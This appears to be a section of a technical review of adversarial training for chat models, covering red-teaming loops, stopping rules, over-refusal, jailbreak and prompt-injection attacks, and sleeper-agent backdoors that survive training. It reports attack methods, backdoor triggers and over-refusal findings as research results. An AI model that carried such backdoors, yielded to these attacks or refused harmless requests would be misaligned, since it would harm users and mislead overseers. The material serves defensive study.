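To measure variety, Tava converted each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each request $b$, the average distance between the prompts written for it after $u$ updates is $d_b(u)$. The share of the original variety that remains is

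$$\mathrm{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

Tava decided in advance to call an attacker less diverse if this figure and its whole 95% confidence interval were below 0.75 and the attacker was still effective. The three runs ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. The share of requests on which the attacker's first attempt succeeded against the original defender rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%. Fictional and hypothetical framings rose from 14% of successful attacks in the first three updates to 63% in the last three.

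Variety fell unevenly. In two runs it first rose well above its starting level, and in one it recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates before falling again. Part of the decline occurred because prompts got longer, and longer prompts tend to look more alike by this measure. Comparing prompts of similar length gave values of about 0.7, with confidence intervals that extended above 0.75. The measure is also a poor guide to the number of strategies. The first and third runs both scored 0.63, although the first ended with 79% of its successes in one type of framing and the third spread its successes over four types.

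Tava chose the stopping point during training. Tava checked the criterion every four rounds, and no run met it at rounds 4 or 8. After update 22, measurements from all three runs were below the threshold. Tava then decided to end training after the round 12 checks, partly because of the budget, and all three runs passed those checks. Tava acknowledges that stopping after a favourable reading makes the final figures look more certain than they are. The long downward trend is better evidence than the last check, but it is impossible to tell from these runs whether variety would have recovered later.

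Tava had also written a rule to abandon a run if the attacker kept producing invalid prompts, lost nearly all its earlier success, or went six attempts without enough signal to learn from. None of the runs triggered the rule, so an attacker can lose variety without showing any of these problems.

### A better defender or a narrower attacker

The attacker's success rate can fall during the loop because the defender has improved or because the attacker has come to use fewer kinds of attack. Suppose an attacker begins with ten framings, each working on 40% of requests. In one loop, the defender learns to resist all ten, and each now works on 5%. In another, the attacker comes to use only one framing, stories, and the defender learns to resist only that one.

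| Test | Defender resists all ten framings | Defender resists only stories |
|---|---|---|
| Current attacker against current defender | 5% | 5% |
| Current attacker against original defender | 40% | 40% |
| All ten framings against current defender | 5% | 36.5% |

Only the last test distinguishes the two loops. Testing the attacker on the original defender, as Tava did, shows that the attacker still works but doesn't measure how varied its attacks are. If the attacker no longer tries the other nine framings, it won't reveal that they work, so the second loop may appear to have settled while the defender is still weak.

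Markasserithodi and colleagues produced a real example of the second loop by training a defender only on PAIR attacks. On one set of requests, the harmfulness score fell from 0.629 to 0.080 for PAIR but went from 0.472 to 0.477 for persuasion attacks. After one round with the CHASE attacker's prompts, the score was 0.241 for persuasion but still 0.451 for PAIR.

Saved copies of both models allow a more thorough check. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a loop at OpenAI aimed mainly at prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page. They tested attackers from different stages of training against earlier and later defenders. Later attackers did better against nearly every defender, so they had not simply specialized in beating the latest one. Attackers trained against a fixed defender worked mainly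 on that defender.

Training an attacker against one defender often made its attacks narrow, even when the defender was learning too. Using several defenders with different weaknesses helped, because no single trick worked on all of them. Wallace and colleagues then used the attacker to help train GPT-5.6. They held out the stronger half of the attacks, some datasets and all the coding tasks for testing. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks, depending on the held-out group. This is good evidence of a broader defence, although most of the attacks came from the same attacker model.

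Liu and colleagues found that attacks can stay varied when one model plays both attacker and defender. An attacker trained against a fixed defender came to rely on a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, while the attacks from the model playing both roles were 17.8% more varied. This is compatible with Tava's result, which came from comparing each attacker with its untrained version. A learning defender may slow the loss of variety without preventing it.

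### Text attacks and hidden-state attacks

All of these loops attack with text, and GPT-Red also uses images, but none searches for harmful changes to hidden states. Developers could combine text and latent attacks by using text attacks to collect prompts in each round and latent attacks within each training step. DAT already does something similar with generated prompts and perturbed embeddings.

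In latent adversarial training, the inner attack finds new perturbations at every step, so they never become outdated as a stored set of prompts does. Another round does more than extend training only if it changes where the inner attack searches, for example by adding new requests or choosing different layers. The choice of layers may be worth reconsidering because the weakest layer can change during training, as it did in Gu and colleagues' models.

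## Stopping rules and what each one shows

A stopping rule can end a single attack, a training run or a whole series of rounds, and the limits on the shorter processes affect what the longer ones show. If every GCG attack ends after 250 steps, a round with no successful attacks shows only that none succeeded within 250 steps.

Rules also differ in what developers measure before they stop:

| Basis for stopping | Example | What the stop shows |
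|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | 1,024 weight updates, or three rounds | How much training took place, but nothing about robustness |
| Robustness on validation data | Keep the saved copy that does best under attack on examples left out of training | Robustness to the same attack on similar new examples |
| No successful attack | End the series when a round finds no failures | The chosen attacks no longer work on the chosen requests |
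| Levelling off | Stop when another round brings little improvement | This attacker has stopped finding much, at least for now |
| Cost of attacking | Stop when an attack needs a set amount of time or computation | Attackers with less than that will often fail, unless they know a cheaper attack |
| Harm to ordinary use | Stop when the model answers too few harmless requests | More training would cost too much, however robust the model is |

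Latent adversarial training usually stops after a fixed budget. This rule is easy to follow, and a lucky test result can't affect when training stops. But a fixed budget can let training run too long.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and tested the classifier throughout. Its error rate on attacked test images fell to 43.2% soon after the first cut in the learning rate. By the end of training it had risen to 51.4%, although the loss on attacked training images was still falling. This pattern, called robust overfitting, occurred on all four image datasets in the study and was worst on ImageNet, where continued training raised the error rate from 62.7% to 85.5%.

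The usual remedy is early stopping. Developers save copies of the model during training and keep the one that does best under attack on validation data, which they use neither for training nor for the final test. With 1,000 validation images, Rice and colleagues chose a copy with an error rate of 46.9% on the test images. The best copy had an error rate of 46.7%, but they could identify it only from the test results, which they warn against using to choose a model.

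Early stopping also changed how good newer methods looked. TRADES, a well-known successor to Mądry and colleagues' method, had a published error rate of 43.4%. Rice and colleagues got 42.3% with the original method on the same kind of network by stopping training at its best point. When they ran TRADES to the end, its error rate rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. A measured difference between two defences can therefore be mostly due to when training was stopped. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that larger perturbation bounds make robust overfitting more severe.

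Language models can overfit in the same way. Zhu and Rao (2023), in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, trained BERT to classify film reviews with three methods that perturb word embeddings, including FreeLB. The loss on attacked training examples fell almost to zero within a few passes through the data. The loss on attacked test examples rose throughout all 100 passes, so there was no early improvement to preserve by stopping.

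Zhu and Rao attribute this to memorisation. When they attacked the training examples again from new random starting points, the models still did well, but their robustness fell once the attack took more than the ten steps used in training. Two standard remedies for overfitting made little difference. A third, called flooding, replaces the training loss $J_0$ with

$$J=|J_0-b|+b$$

where $b$ is a small number such as 0.1. If $J_0$ falls below $b$, the sign of the gradient flips and training pushes the loss back up, so the model cannot fit every attacked example perfectly. With flooding, the test loss under PGD no longer rose.

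The benefit did not always extend to attacks on real text. Against TextFooler, which replaces words with similar ones, flooding raised FreeLB's accuracy from 8.9% to 11.9% but lowered another method's accuracy from 14.6% to 11.2%. Developers who validate only with embedding attacks may therefore stop training at the wrong point for robustness to text attacks.

Some layers may need to stop learning sooner than others. Nguyen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On Intriguing Layer-Wise Properties of Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, found that robust overfitting comes mostly from training the later layers, and that restraining only those layers eliminated it. *The Effectiveness of Random Forgetting for Robust Generalization* (2024) similarly reports that resetting some weights in the last two of an image classifier's four blocks during training narrowed the gap between robustness on training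 and test images, while resetting the early blocks often reduced test robustness.

The pattern does not hold for every kind of overfitting. A network trained on single-step attacks can suddenly lose nearly all its robustness to multi-step ones. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* that the earlier layers distort first when this happens. All of this evidence comes from classifiers, so it gives developers of chat models a reason to track validation robustness, but they can't use it to decide how many updates to run.

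### Adversarial Self-Distillation

The most detailed public record of a series of rounds on chat models comes from Akhondzadeh and colleagues, who published Adversarial Self-Distillation (ASD) in October 2026. Most adversarial training teaches a model to reproduce a prepared refusal. ASD instead corrects the model while it is writing its own harmful answer, using a frozen copy of the same model as the teacher. Each round works as follows:

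1. The program makes about 228,000 attack attempts on 100 training requests. The attacks are GCG, PAIR, best-of-N, AutoDAN and prompts written by a diffusion model. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the pool also includes plain requests. It keeps up to 16 successful prompts for each combination of request and attack.
2. The program freezes a copy of the current model as the teacher. The teacher sees only the plain request, which it normally refuses. For Llama, the teacher also receives an instruction to refuse. The program drops any request with which the teacher still complies.
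3. For each weight update, the program draws attacked prompts for eight requests, and the model being trained, called the student, usually writes four answers to each.
4. A judge picks out the harmful answers. At every token of those answers, the update moves the student's probabilities for the next token towards the teacher's.
5. The same update compares student and teacher on ordinary requests, so that the student's normal behaviour changes little.
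6. The round ends after eight passes through the requests that still have working attacks, or sooner if five updates in a row produce no harmful answer that qualifies for training. The student then becomes the next round's starting model and teacher.

The loss at each token is a version of the KL divergence,

$$\sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where $p(v)$ is the student's probability for token $v$ under attack and $q(v)$ is the teacher's without one. Suppose the student gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and the first word of a refusal 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The loss is about 1.14. If training changes the student's probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9, the loss falls to 0.02.

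Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for ten rounds. After each round, they tested the model on 100 JailbreakBench requests that were not in the training data. They counted a request as broken if any of five tests succeeded on it: GCG, PAIR, best-of-N, diffusion-written prompts, or 1,000 samples of the plain request. For some rounds, they ran only the plain-request test.

| Rounds completed | Successful attacks on training requests | Held-out requests broken by any attack | Held-out requests broken by plain sampling | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
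|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21,566 | 100% | 37% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 1,856 | 93% | 37% | 73.2% |
| 2 | 117 | – | 15% | 57.2% |
| 3 | 88 | 34% | 15% | 60.0% |
| 4 | 90 | – | 21% | 62.4% |
| 5 | 25 | 23% | 12% | 56.8% |
| 6 | 13 | – | 9% | 52.4% |
| 7 | 1 | 8% | 5% | 44.0% |
| 8 | 2 | – | 6% | 44.8% |
| 9 | 2 | 14% | 10% | 43.2% |
| 10 | – | 16% | 15% | 44.4% |

The number of successful training attacks is a poor guide to how many weaknesses remain. After the first round it had fallen by 91%, but 93% of the held-out requests were still breakable. A developer might reasonably have stopped when the number levelled off between rounds 2 and 4, but it then fell from 90 to 1 over the next three rounds.

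The number of successful training attacks on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct fell from 32,894 to 11 before the fifth and last round. After that round, 14% of the held-out requests were breakable, and the share of harmless requests the model answered had fallen from 84.0% before training to 31.2%.

ASD did much better than the released DAT models, on which at least one attack succeeded for 47% of requests with Llama and 44% with Qwen. The comparison favours ASD, however, because it was trained against the same attack methods used in the test, though not on the same requests. Much of the difference came from PAIR, which succeeded on 38% of requests to DAT's Llama model and none to ASD's.

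The rule for ending a round is easy to satisfy when failures are rare. The pools for rounds 8 to 10 on Llama contained one or two prompts each, nearly all of them plain requests that had occasionally drawn a harmful answer. Suppose the model complies with such a request once in 256 samples. Five updates sample 160 answers to it, and there is about a 53% chance that all 160 are harmless and the round ends with the weakness still present. The final test uses 1,000 samples and would detect the weakness 98% of the time. This may be why plain requests account for most of Llama's remaining failures.

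### Choosing a round by its test score

Akhondzadeh and colleagues present round 7 as their main Llama result because it had the lowest share of broken requests in the full test, at 8%. They therefore used the same 100 requests both to choose the round and to report its score. Rounds 7, 9 and 10 average 12.7%. If all three models really had that rate, the lowest of three independent tests would still average about 10%, so the 8% is probably too favourable.

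For the same reason, the rise to 16% by round 10 does not show that the later rounds did harm. If the two tests were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.6 percentage points. The 8-point rise is less than two standard errors, so chance could plausibly explain it.

Both tests used the same requests, so the right calculation depends on which ones were broken in each round. A change this one-sided would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the 8 requests broken at round 7 were all among the 16 broken at round 10, and about 15% of the time if the two groups did not overlap.

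Robust overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the model received almost no adversarial training between the two tests. Rounds 9 and 10 each ended after five updates, the earliest the rule allows, so no harmful answer contributed to training in either. In round 8, only the first update could have included one. Each model comes from a single training run, so nobody knows how much the figures would vary between runs.

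Testing after every round creates a similar problem even when the requests are new each time. Suppose a developer will stop once an attack succeeds on no more than 5 of 100 requests, and the true success rate stays at 10%. The model will pass a single test by luck about 6% of the time, and will pass at least one of ten independent tests about 45% of the time. Tava's decision to stop a run after a favourable reading carries the same risk.

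E-values are one way to allow repeated looks. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to test suspected patterns of behaviour in a model. An e-value is like the result of a fair bet against a hypothesis. The bettor starts with $1. If the hypothesis is true, the bettor has at most $1 on average after each bet, and the chance of the total ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, however often the bettor checks.

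A developer could bet $1 against the hypothesis that attacks can break at least 10% of requests. Each new request that attacks fail to break multiplies the stake by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and each broken request halves it. The stake reaches $20 after 56 unbroken requests in a row, and each broken request adds about 13 to the number of unbroken requests needed. The developer can stop at any point without invalidating the result.

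This works only while the model stays the same, as Madras and colleagues assume, so the stake must return to $1 after another round of training. A developer who expects to test ten versions could require the stake to reach $200 for each one, which takes 98 requests in a row that fail to break the model and keeps the total risk of a false pass below 5%. Madras and colleagues' program stops testing a suspected pattern once the evidence reaches a preset level or after a preset number of tests.

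### No successes in 227,944 attempts

The strictest rule in common use is to continue training until no attack succeeds. Akhondzadeh and colleagues did this with a comparison model based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained it with the same kind of loop as ASD, except that the student learned to reproduce the teacher's refusal word for word. After three rounds, none of 227,944 attempts on the training requests succeeded, so they did not run a fourth.

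A standard calculation turns such a result into an upper limit. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, the probability of no successes in $n$ attempts is

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-np}$$

The probability of no successes in $n$ independent attempts, each with success probability $p$, is about $e^{-np}$. This equals 5% when $np=\ln 20$, or about 3. If no attempt succeeds, $p$ is therefore below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For 227,944 attempts, the limit is about 1.3 successes per 100,000.

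That limit does not apply to this model's robustness in general, because the attempts were not independent. About 2,280 of them targeted each of only 100 requests, and attempts on the same request tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, there would be only 100 independent trials, and the limit would be 3% of requests.

Even the 3% figure would be valid only for requests like those in the trial, under the same five attack methods, which the loop used in every round. More importantly, the model had trained on these exact requests, so it could have learned to refuse them without learning much about others.

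At least one attack succeeded on 2 of the 100 held-out requests, which is compatible with a true rate of about 0.2% to 7%. Both failures came from sampling the plain request 1,000 times, which was not one of the five methods used in this model's training. The model is quite robust by this test, but the evidence comes from the 100 held-out requests, not the 227,944 attempts. It also answered only 3.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest.

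Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a more general way to judge a test with no failures. Let $q_1$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds against an unsafe model and $q_0$ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. After $n$ independent failed attempts, the odds that the model is unsafe change by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

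Suppose an unsafe model gives harmful answers to 1 in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable model to 1 in 2,000. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, that result is 0.77 times as likely for an unsafe model as for an acceptable one, so it is barely informative. If the rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, the factor is 0.07, which is substantial evidence that the model is acceptable.

The type of attack can matter more than the number of attempts. If an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts with the 1-in-1,000 rate would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence. An attack that works equally well on both kinds of model, or fails on both, provides no evidence. If a model that had only memorised 100 refusals would also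 withstand all 227,944 attempts, the result cannot distinguish it from a generally robust one.

Fixed attack sets also have this weakness with the strongest models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests of three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. Prompts that only disguised a request almost never worked, and most of the remaining failures came from attacks that adapted to the model's answers. The newest model, Fable 5.1, was the least robust. Two attack methods had a success rate of 8.19% against it, compared with 2.72% against Fable 5. A passing result for one version therefore doesn't guarantee that the next version will pass.

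### Refusing at the first word

A model that nearly always begins with a refusal can pass these tests and still comply if an attacker gets it past the opening. Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that ordinary refusal training can leave this weakness unchanged. Their proof assumes that training can set the next-token probabilities independently after every possible opening.

Two models can have the same training loss but behave differently after one compliant opening that training never covered. One might always stop complying and refuse at that point, while the other always continues to comply. If they behave identically everywhere else and the opening occurs with probability 0.001, their overall refusal rates differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, so sampling a few answers would probably not reveal the difference.

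ASD tries to close this gap by training on the openings that the student actually writes. For an opening $w$, let $r_S(w)$ be the chance that the attacked student eventually refuses and $r_T(w)$ the chance that the teacher does. Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that

$$|r_S(w)-r_T(w)|\le\sqrt{K(w)/2}$$

where $K(w)$ is the KL divergence between the ways the two continue the answer. If $K(w)$ is 0.02, the two chances differ by at most 0.1. The result helps only if the teacher itself recovers, and the loss used in practice is an approximation that does not guarantee a small $K(w)$.

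In the recovery test, each model had to continue from the first few tokens of a harmful answer. On Qwen, the ASD model refused more often than the DAT model at every opening length from 1 to 16 tokens. After eight tokens, the DAT model never refused directly, and it often produced repetitive text or stopped. On Llama, the ASD model showed no such gain. After eight tokens, both models gave harmful continuations 9% of the time, and the DAT model refused explicitly in 16% of cases, compared with 6% for the ASD model.

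The Llama model had the lowest share of broken requests in the main test, but this did not predict better recovery after a compliant opening. A stopping rule needs a separate prefilling test if users can supply the start of an answer, as they can with any open-weight model. Recovery also matters without prefilling, because an attacker who samples thousands of answers will sometimes get a compliant opening.

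### Over-refusal as a limit

A model that refuses every request satisfies any stopping rule that counts only successful attacks. Akhondzadeh and colleagues came close to producing such a model when they trained Llama without the ordinary requests. The table compares the resulting models with others trained under the same settings, which differ from those of the ten-round run.

| Training method | Rounds | Held-out requests broken | Harmless requests answered | MMLU accuracy |
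|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASD | 1 | 98% | 75.6% | 63.9% |
| ASD without ordinary requests | 1 | 1% | 0% | 63.0% |
| Copying the teacher's refusal | 1 | 51% | 40.4% | 63.9% |
| Copying the teacher's refusal | 2 | 42% | 6.8% | 63.8% |
| Copying the teacher's refusal | 3 | 2% | 3.6% | 63.5% |
| Copying without ordinary requests | 1 | 4% | 1.2% | 63.5% |

Even the model that refused every harmless XSTest request scored less than a percentage point below the original model's 63.8% on MMLU. Multiple-choice tests are nearly useless for limiting over-refusal because they don't give the model a chance to refuse.

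A better limit is a minimum share of harmless requests that the model must answer. With a minimum of 60%, developers of the ten-round Llama model could have used round 3 or 4 but no later round. At round 3, at least one attack still succeeded on 34% of the held-out requests. The limit also needs to allow for chance. XSTest has 250 harmless requests, so a measured share near 60% has a standard error of about 3 points, and the dip to 57.2% at round 2 may have been partly noise.

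An average refusal rate can hide differences between kinds of request. After five rounds of ASD, the Qwen model refused 92% of harmless requests for definitions, compared with none before training, and 68% of requests that used a word such as "kill" in an innocent sense. When a user asked how to terminate a Python process, the model's reply described the request as inappropriate and then gave the commands. Developers could set limits on the refusal rate for the kinds of request that matter most to their users, as well as on the overall rate.

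### The cost of an attack

Attack success rates don't distinguish a jailbreak that works on the first attempt from one that takes hundreds. Two 2026 proposals account for the attacker's effort, and either could be used to decide when to stop training.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures an attack's effort by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, including those of the target, the judge and any attacker model. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so processing 1,000 tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 trillion. The paper plots the share of requests on which the attack succeeds against the average computation used per request. One summary of this curve is the computation at which the attack has succeeded on half the requests. Another is the average risk gained per unit of computation, which is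 useful when an attack never reaches half.

The experiment compared Qwen3-4B with a version given additional safety training by reinforcement learning. The tests used 200 harmful requests and at most ten attack steps. The template attack puts the request into ready-made jailbreak wording.

| Attack | Requests broken, ordinary → safety-trained | Trillion operations to break half, ordinary → safety-trained |
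|---|---|---|
| Templates | 86% → 83% | 21.2 → 24.5 |
| PAIR | 98% → 75% | 31.3 → 44.8 |
| GCG | 36% → 67% | Not reached → 189.0 |

Safety training increased the compute needed for attacks in ordinary language but greatly reduced it for GCG. A developer who looked only at PAIR would have seen steady progress. A stopping rule based on the compute an attack needs should therefore use the attack that needs the least. Here that is the template attack, and its compute hardly changed. Running it on all 200 requests took 30 to 60 minutes on one processor, or 9 to 18 seconds per request, so even doubling that time would deter few people.

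Measuring only attacks optimised on the target model can also overstate the compute an attacker needs. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised GCG strings on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and used them on an 8-billion-parameter model, where they succeeded on 15% of requests.

The same study shows why later training can invalidate an earlier decision to stop. In the Tulu 3 family of models, the template attack needed 52.4 trillion operations to succeed on half the requests after supervised fine-tuning. It needed 40.9 trillion after preference training and 25.7 trillion after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Developers who make a model robust and then train it for something else need to test it again. Ehghaghi and colleagues did not try attacks designed around a particular defence, which could need fewer operations than any attack in the table.

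Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, count calls to the target model instead, because each one gives the operator another chance to detect the attack. If $S$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $K$ is the number of calls after the first, and $N$ is the most allowed, the score for each request is

$$\max\{0,\;S-c\,(K/N)^2\}$$

and they average the scores over all requests. They set $c$ to 0.2, so a success always scores at least 0.8.

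That setting limits how much the score can add to the ordinary success rate. GCG's success rate on Vicuna-7B fell from 54% to 45.3% after the discount. PAIR's rate fell by exactly a fifth on all three models, for example from 60% to 48% on Zephyr-7B, because the researchers ran it for all 20 steps every time and so applied the full penalty to each success. For PAIR, the new score therefore adds no information. A simpler stopping rule would compare the number of calls an attack needs to succeed on a given share of requests with the number an operator could realistically detect or block.

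### What to decide beforehand

Robust overfitting, selection on test data and over-refusal can all make a stopping point look better than it is. Developers can guard against this by writing the rule down before the first round, including:

- **The model.** The rule applies to the final version, after any later training or compression.
- **The attacks and their budgets.** The final test should include attacks that adapt to the current model and at least one method absent from training. It should also cover repeated sampling of plain requests and, where users can supply it, a compliant opening.
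- **The judge and the definition of success.** *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that the ranking of seven models depended on how the researchers measured success. Developers should therefore name the judge and its threshold and say whether they count attempts or requests.
- **Three sets of requests.** Developers train on one, use another to choose the round, and open the last only once, to report the result.
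- **The number of tests and the evidence required.** With a single final test, 59 independent requests without a failure rule out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. Ruling out 1% takes 299.
- **A limit on over-refusal.** This should come from open-ended harmless requests, with a margin for chance.

The rule should also cover the case where training cannot meet every limit. Suppose the developers of the ten-round Llama model had required that attacks succeed on no more than 10% of held-out requests and that the model answer at least 60% of harmless requests. No fully tested round met both conditions. A rule fixed in advance would require the developers to report that the method had failed, rather than let them drop the requirement about harmless requests and choose round 7.

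## What repeated training does not fix

A model can meet every condition of a carefully written stopping rule and still be unsafe. Training may have hidden a harmful behaviour instead of removing it, attackers may try something the developers never thought of, or each repair may leave the model open to another attack. Researchers disagree about whether better attacks during training can solve these problems.

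### Backdoors that survive training

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues built a real language model with a flaw similar to the one in Hubinger's thought experiment, where a model misbehaves when it sees the factors of RSA-2048. This "sleeper agent" behaved harmfully only when its prompt indicated that the year was 2024. According to a summary by Sheshadri and colleagues, adversarial training often failed to remove this backdoor and could even strengthen it.

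If no attack in training includes the trigger, the model already behaves well on the training prompts, so nothing in the loss pushes it to change the backdoor. It is less clear why training would strengthen a backdoor. Perhaps some attacks set it off without containing the exact trigger. Training on those near misses could make the model respond only to the real trigger, which would make the backdoor harder to find.

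Casper and colleagues found that backdoors sometimes grew stronger during further training. They gave a text generator eight backdoors, each triggered by a keyword and producing a nonsense string, then trained it further on data without the triggers. With some settings and stopping points, the model became more likely to produce the nonsense after the keyword. This happened with latent attacks, embedding attacks and random noise. Since noise had the same effect, the cause may be the extra training itself rather than the search for harmful perturbations.

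The benefit of latent attacks also varied. They removed the same backdoors from the text generator better than embedding attacks did with one training dataset and worse with the other. In the image classifier, latent training worked much better than pixel-level training when the trigger was a patch pasted onto the picture, but barely better when it was a natural feature of the scene. Developers who do not know the trigger cannot tell which of these cases applies to their model.

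Those attacks were untargeted, and Sheshadri and colleagues got much better results with targeted ones. They used five chat models that another team had trained to give harmful answers whenever a secret keyword appeared in the prompt. They assumed the developers did not know the keyword but had a rough idea of the bad behaviour, so they trained the models on a general collection of harmful and harmless answers. The baseline was preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. Their version also perturbed layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 to push the model towards the harmful answer.

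A separate model scored the responses, with higher scores for safer ones. The table gives the average scores for four of the backdoors.

| Trigger | Original model, with trigger | After preference training, with trigger | With latent attacks added, with trigger | With latent attacks added, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
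| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Preference training alone made the fifth backdoor stronger. When the team also trained on guesses at the trigger, the score for that backdoor was −12.7 without latent attacks and 2.4 with them.

Latent training greatly weakened the backdoors, but at least one of them probably survived in part. If training had removed a backdoor completely, the trigger would make little difference to the score. In the four original models, the trigger lowered the score by 8 to 15 points. After latent training, it still lowered the score by 1 to 2 points in three models and by 4 in the ILoveAppleJuice model. A meaningless keyword might slightly worsen any model's answers, but probably not by 4 points.

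The experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues supports a narrower claim than their suggestion that the method solves the sleeper-agent problem. It used different models, and the researchers knew roughly what behaviour to look for. Developers can aim an attack at a hidden behaviour they suspect, such as harmful chat answers, but not at one nobody has thought of.

### Knowledge that comes back

Unlearning raises the same question about knowledge. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B to forget potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. They used gradient ascent and representation misdirection (RMU), each with and without latent attacks. Gradient ascent trains the model to predict text on these subjects badly. RMU pushes the hidden states that such text produces towards a random point.

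They then tried to bring the knowledge back by retraining each model on just two examples from the forgotten texts, up to 20 times. On average, this closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models' test scores without latent attacks, and 59.9% with them. Two examples can't teach a model a whole subject, so most of the recovered knowledge must still have been in the model.

The table shows two of the comparisons. The tests are multiple-choice, and guessing would score 25%.

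| Subject and method | Original model | After unlearning | After retraining on two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, gradient ascent | 62.5% | 37.4% | 63.0% |
| Biology, gradient ascent with latent attacks | 62.5% | 26.9% | 55.4% |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 43.2% | 28.4% | 35.0% |
| Cybersecurity, RMU with latent attacks | 43.2% | 24.4% | 31.0% |

In cybersecurity, both models regained 6.6 points. The latent-trained model recovered a smaller share of the gap only because it had started lower. In biology, the latent-trained model regained slightly more points than the other. In these two comparisons, latent attacks made the model forget more at first but did not slow its relearning.

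Latent attacks also helped when Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-2 to forget Harry Potter. The model revealed less of what it had learned about the books when they asked in Spanish, used jailbreaks or supplied summaries. However, it scored 1.7 percentage points lower on general knowledge than with the same method without latent attacks.

Retraining requires access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service, so the danger is greatest for open-weight models. Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesised that latent training removes the parts of the network responsible for bad behaviour, but they write that their results support this idea without confirming it.

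### Attacks that the developers did not try

In the broadest recent test of published defences, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

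Three of the 12 defences train the model on examples of attacks. Against one of them, a standard, fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Adaptive attacks on the other two succeeded every time. Four other defences use a separate filter to detect attacks, and the most resistant of these failed 71% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants, who did better than automated search. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69%, while the participants as a group succeeded in all of them. A scenario counted as broken if anyone in the group succeeded, so this is weak evidence of what a single attacker could do. The researchers also deliberately set no tight limit on computation. Their results show that these defences can fail, but not how much effort a typical attacker would need.

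Nasr and colleagues compare the three trained defences with early work on images, where training on weak attacks or attacks prepared in advance also failed. In their view, only training that optimises new attacks during training has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kind of attack it uses. Latent adversarial training does optimise new attacks, but it attacks hidden states, which users can't do. That may be why PAIR worked so well in Akhondzadeh and colleagues' retest of the latent-trained Llama-3 model.

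Adaptive testing in 2026 gave similar results for much larger models. OpenAI had been training its models on attacks from early versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2. Wallace and colleagues report that the finished version still found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. It also attacked a real AI agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office and achieved all three of its goals, including cancelling another customer's order.

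### When a weak inner attack hides a failure

Robustness measured during training can also be an illusion. The inner attack follows the gradient, so it may fail either because the model has become safe or because the gradient no longer leads to the remaining failures. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named the second case "obfuscated gradients" in 2018.

Suppose a hidden state is a single number, and the attack may change it by up to 1 in either direction. Before training, the loss rises steadily from 0 at no change to 1 at a change of +1, so a gradient attack can follow the slope to the worst point. Training could fix this by reducing the loss to 0 everywhere. But it could also reduce the loss to 0 only for changes up to 0.6 and leave it at 1 beyond that. An attack that starts from no change then has no slope to follow and stays where it is. The training loss is 0 in both cases, but in the second,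 changes above 0.6 still cause the failure.

Random starting points can reveal the difference. A random start between −1 and 1 has a 20% chance of landing above 0.6, where the failure is, so at least one of ten starts will land there about 89% of the time. A real hidden state has thousands of numbers for each token, and the failures may occupy so little of that space that random starts almost never land on them.

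A weak inner attack makes misleading gradients more likely, because training only has to defeat that attack. In an extreme case, image classifiers withstood single-step attacks and then suddenly failed against multi-step ones. Developers can check for the problem by giving the attack more steps and starting points than it had in training, and by comparing it with attacks that use no gradients. If the gradient-free attacks succeed much more often, the gradients may be misleading.

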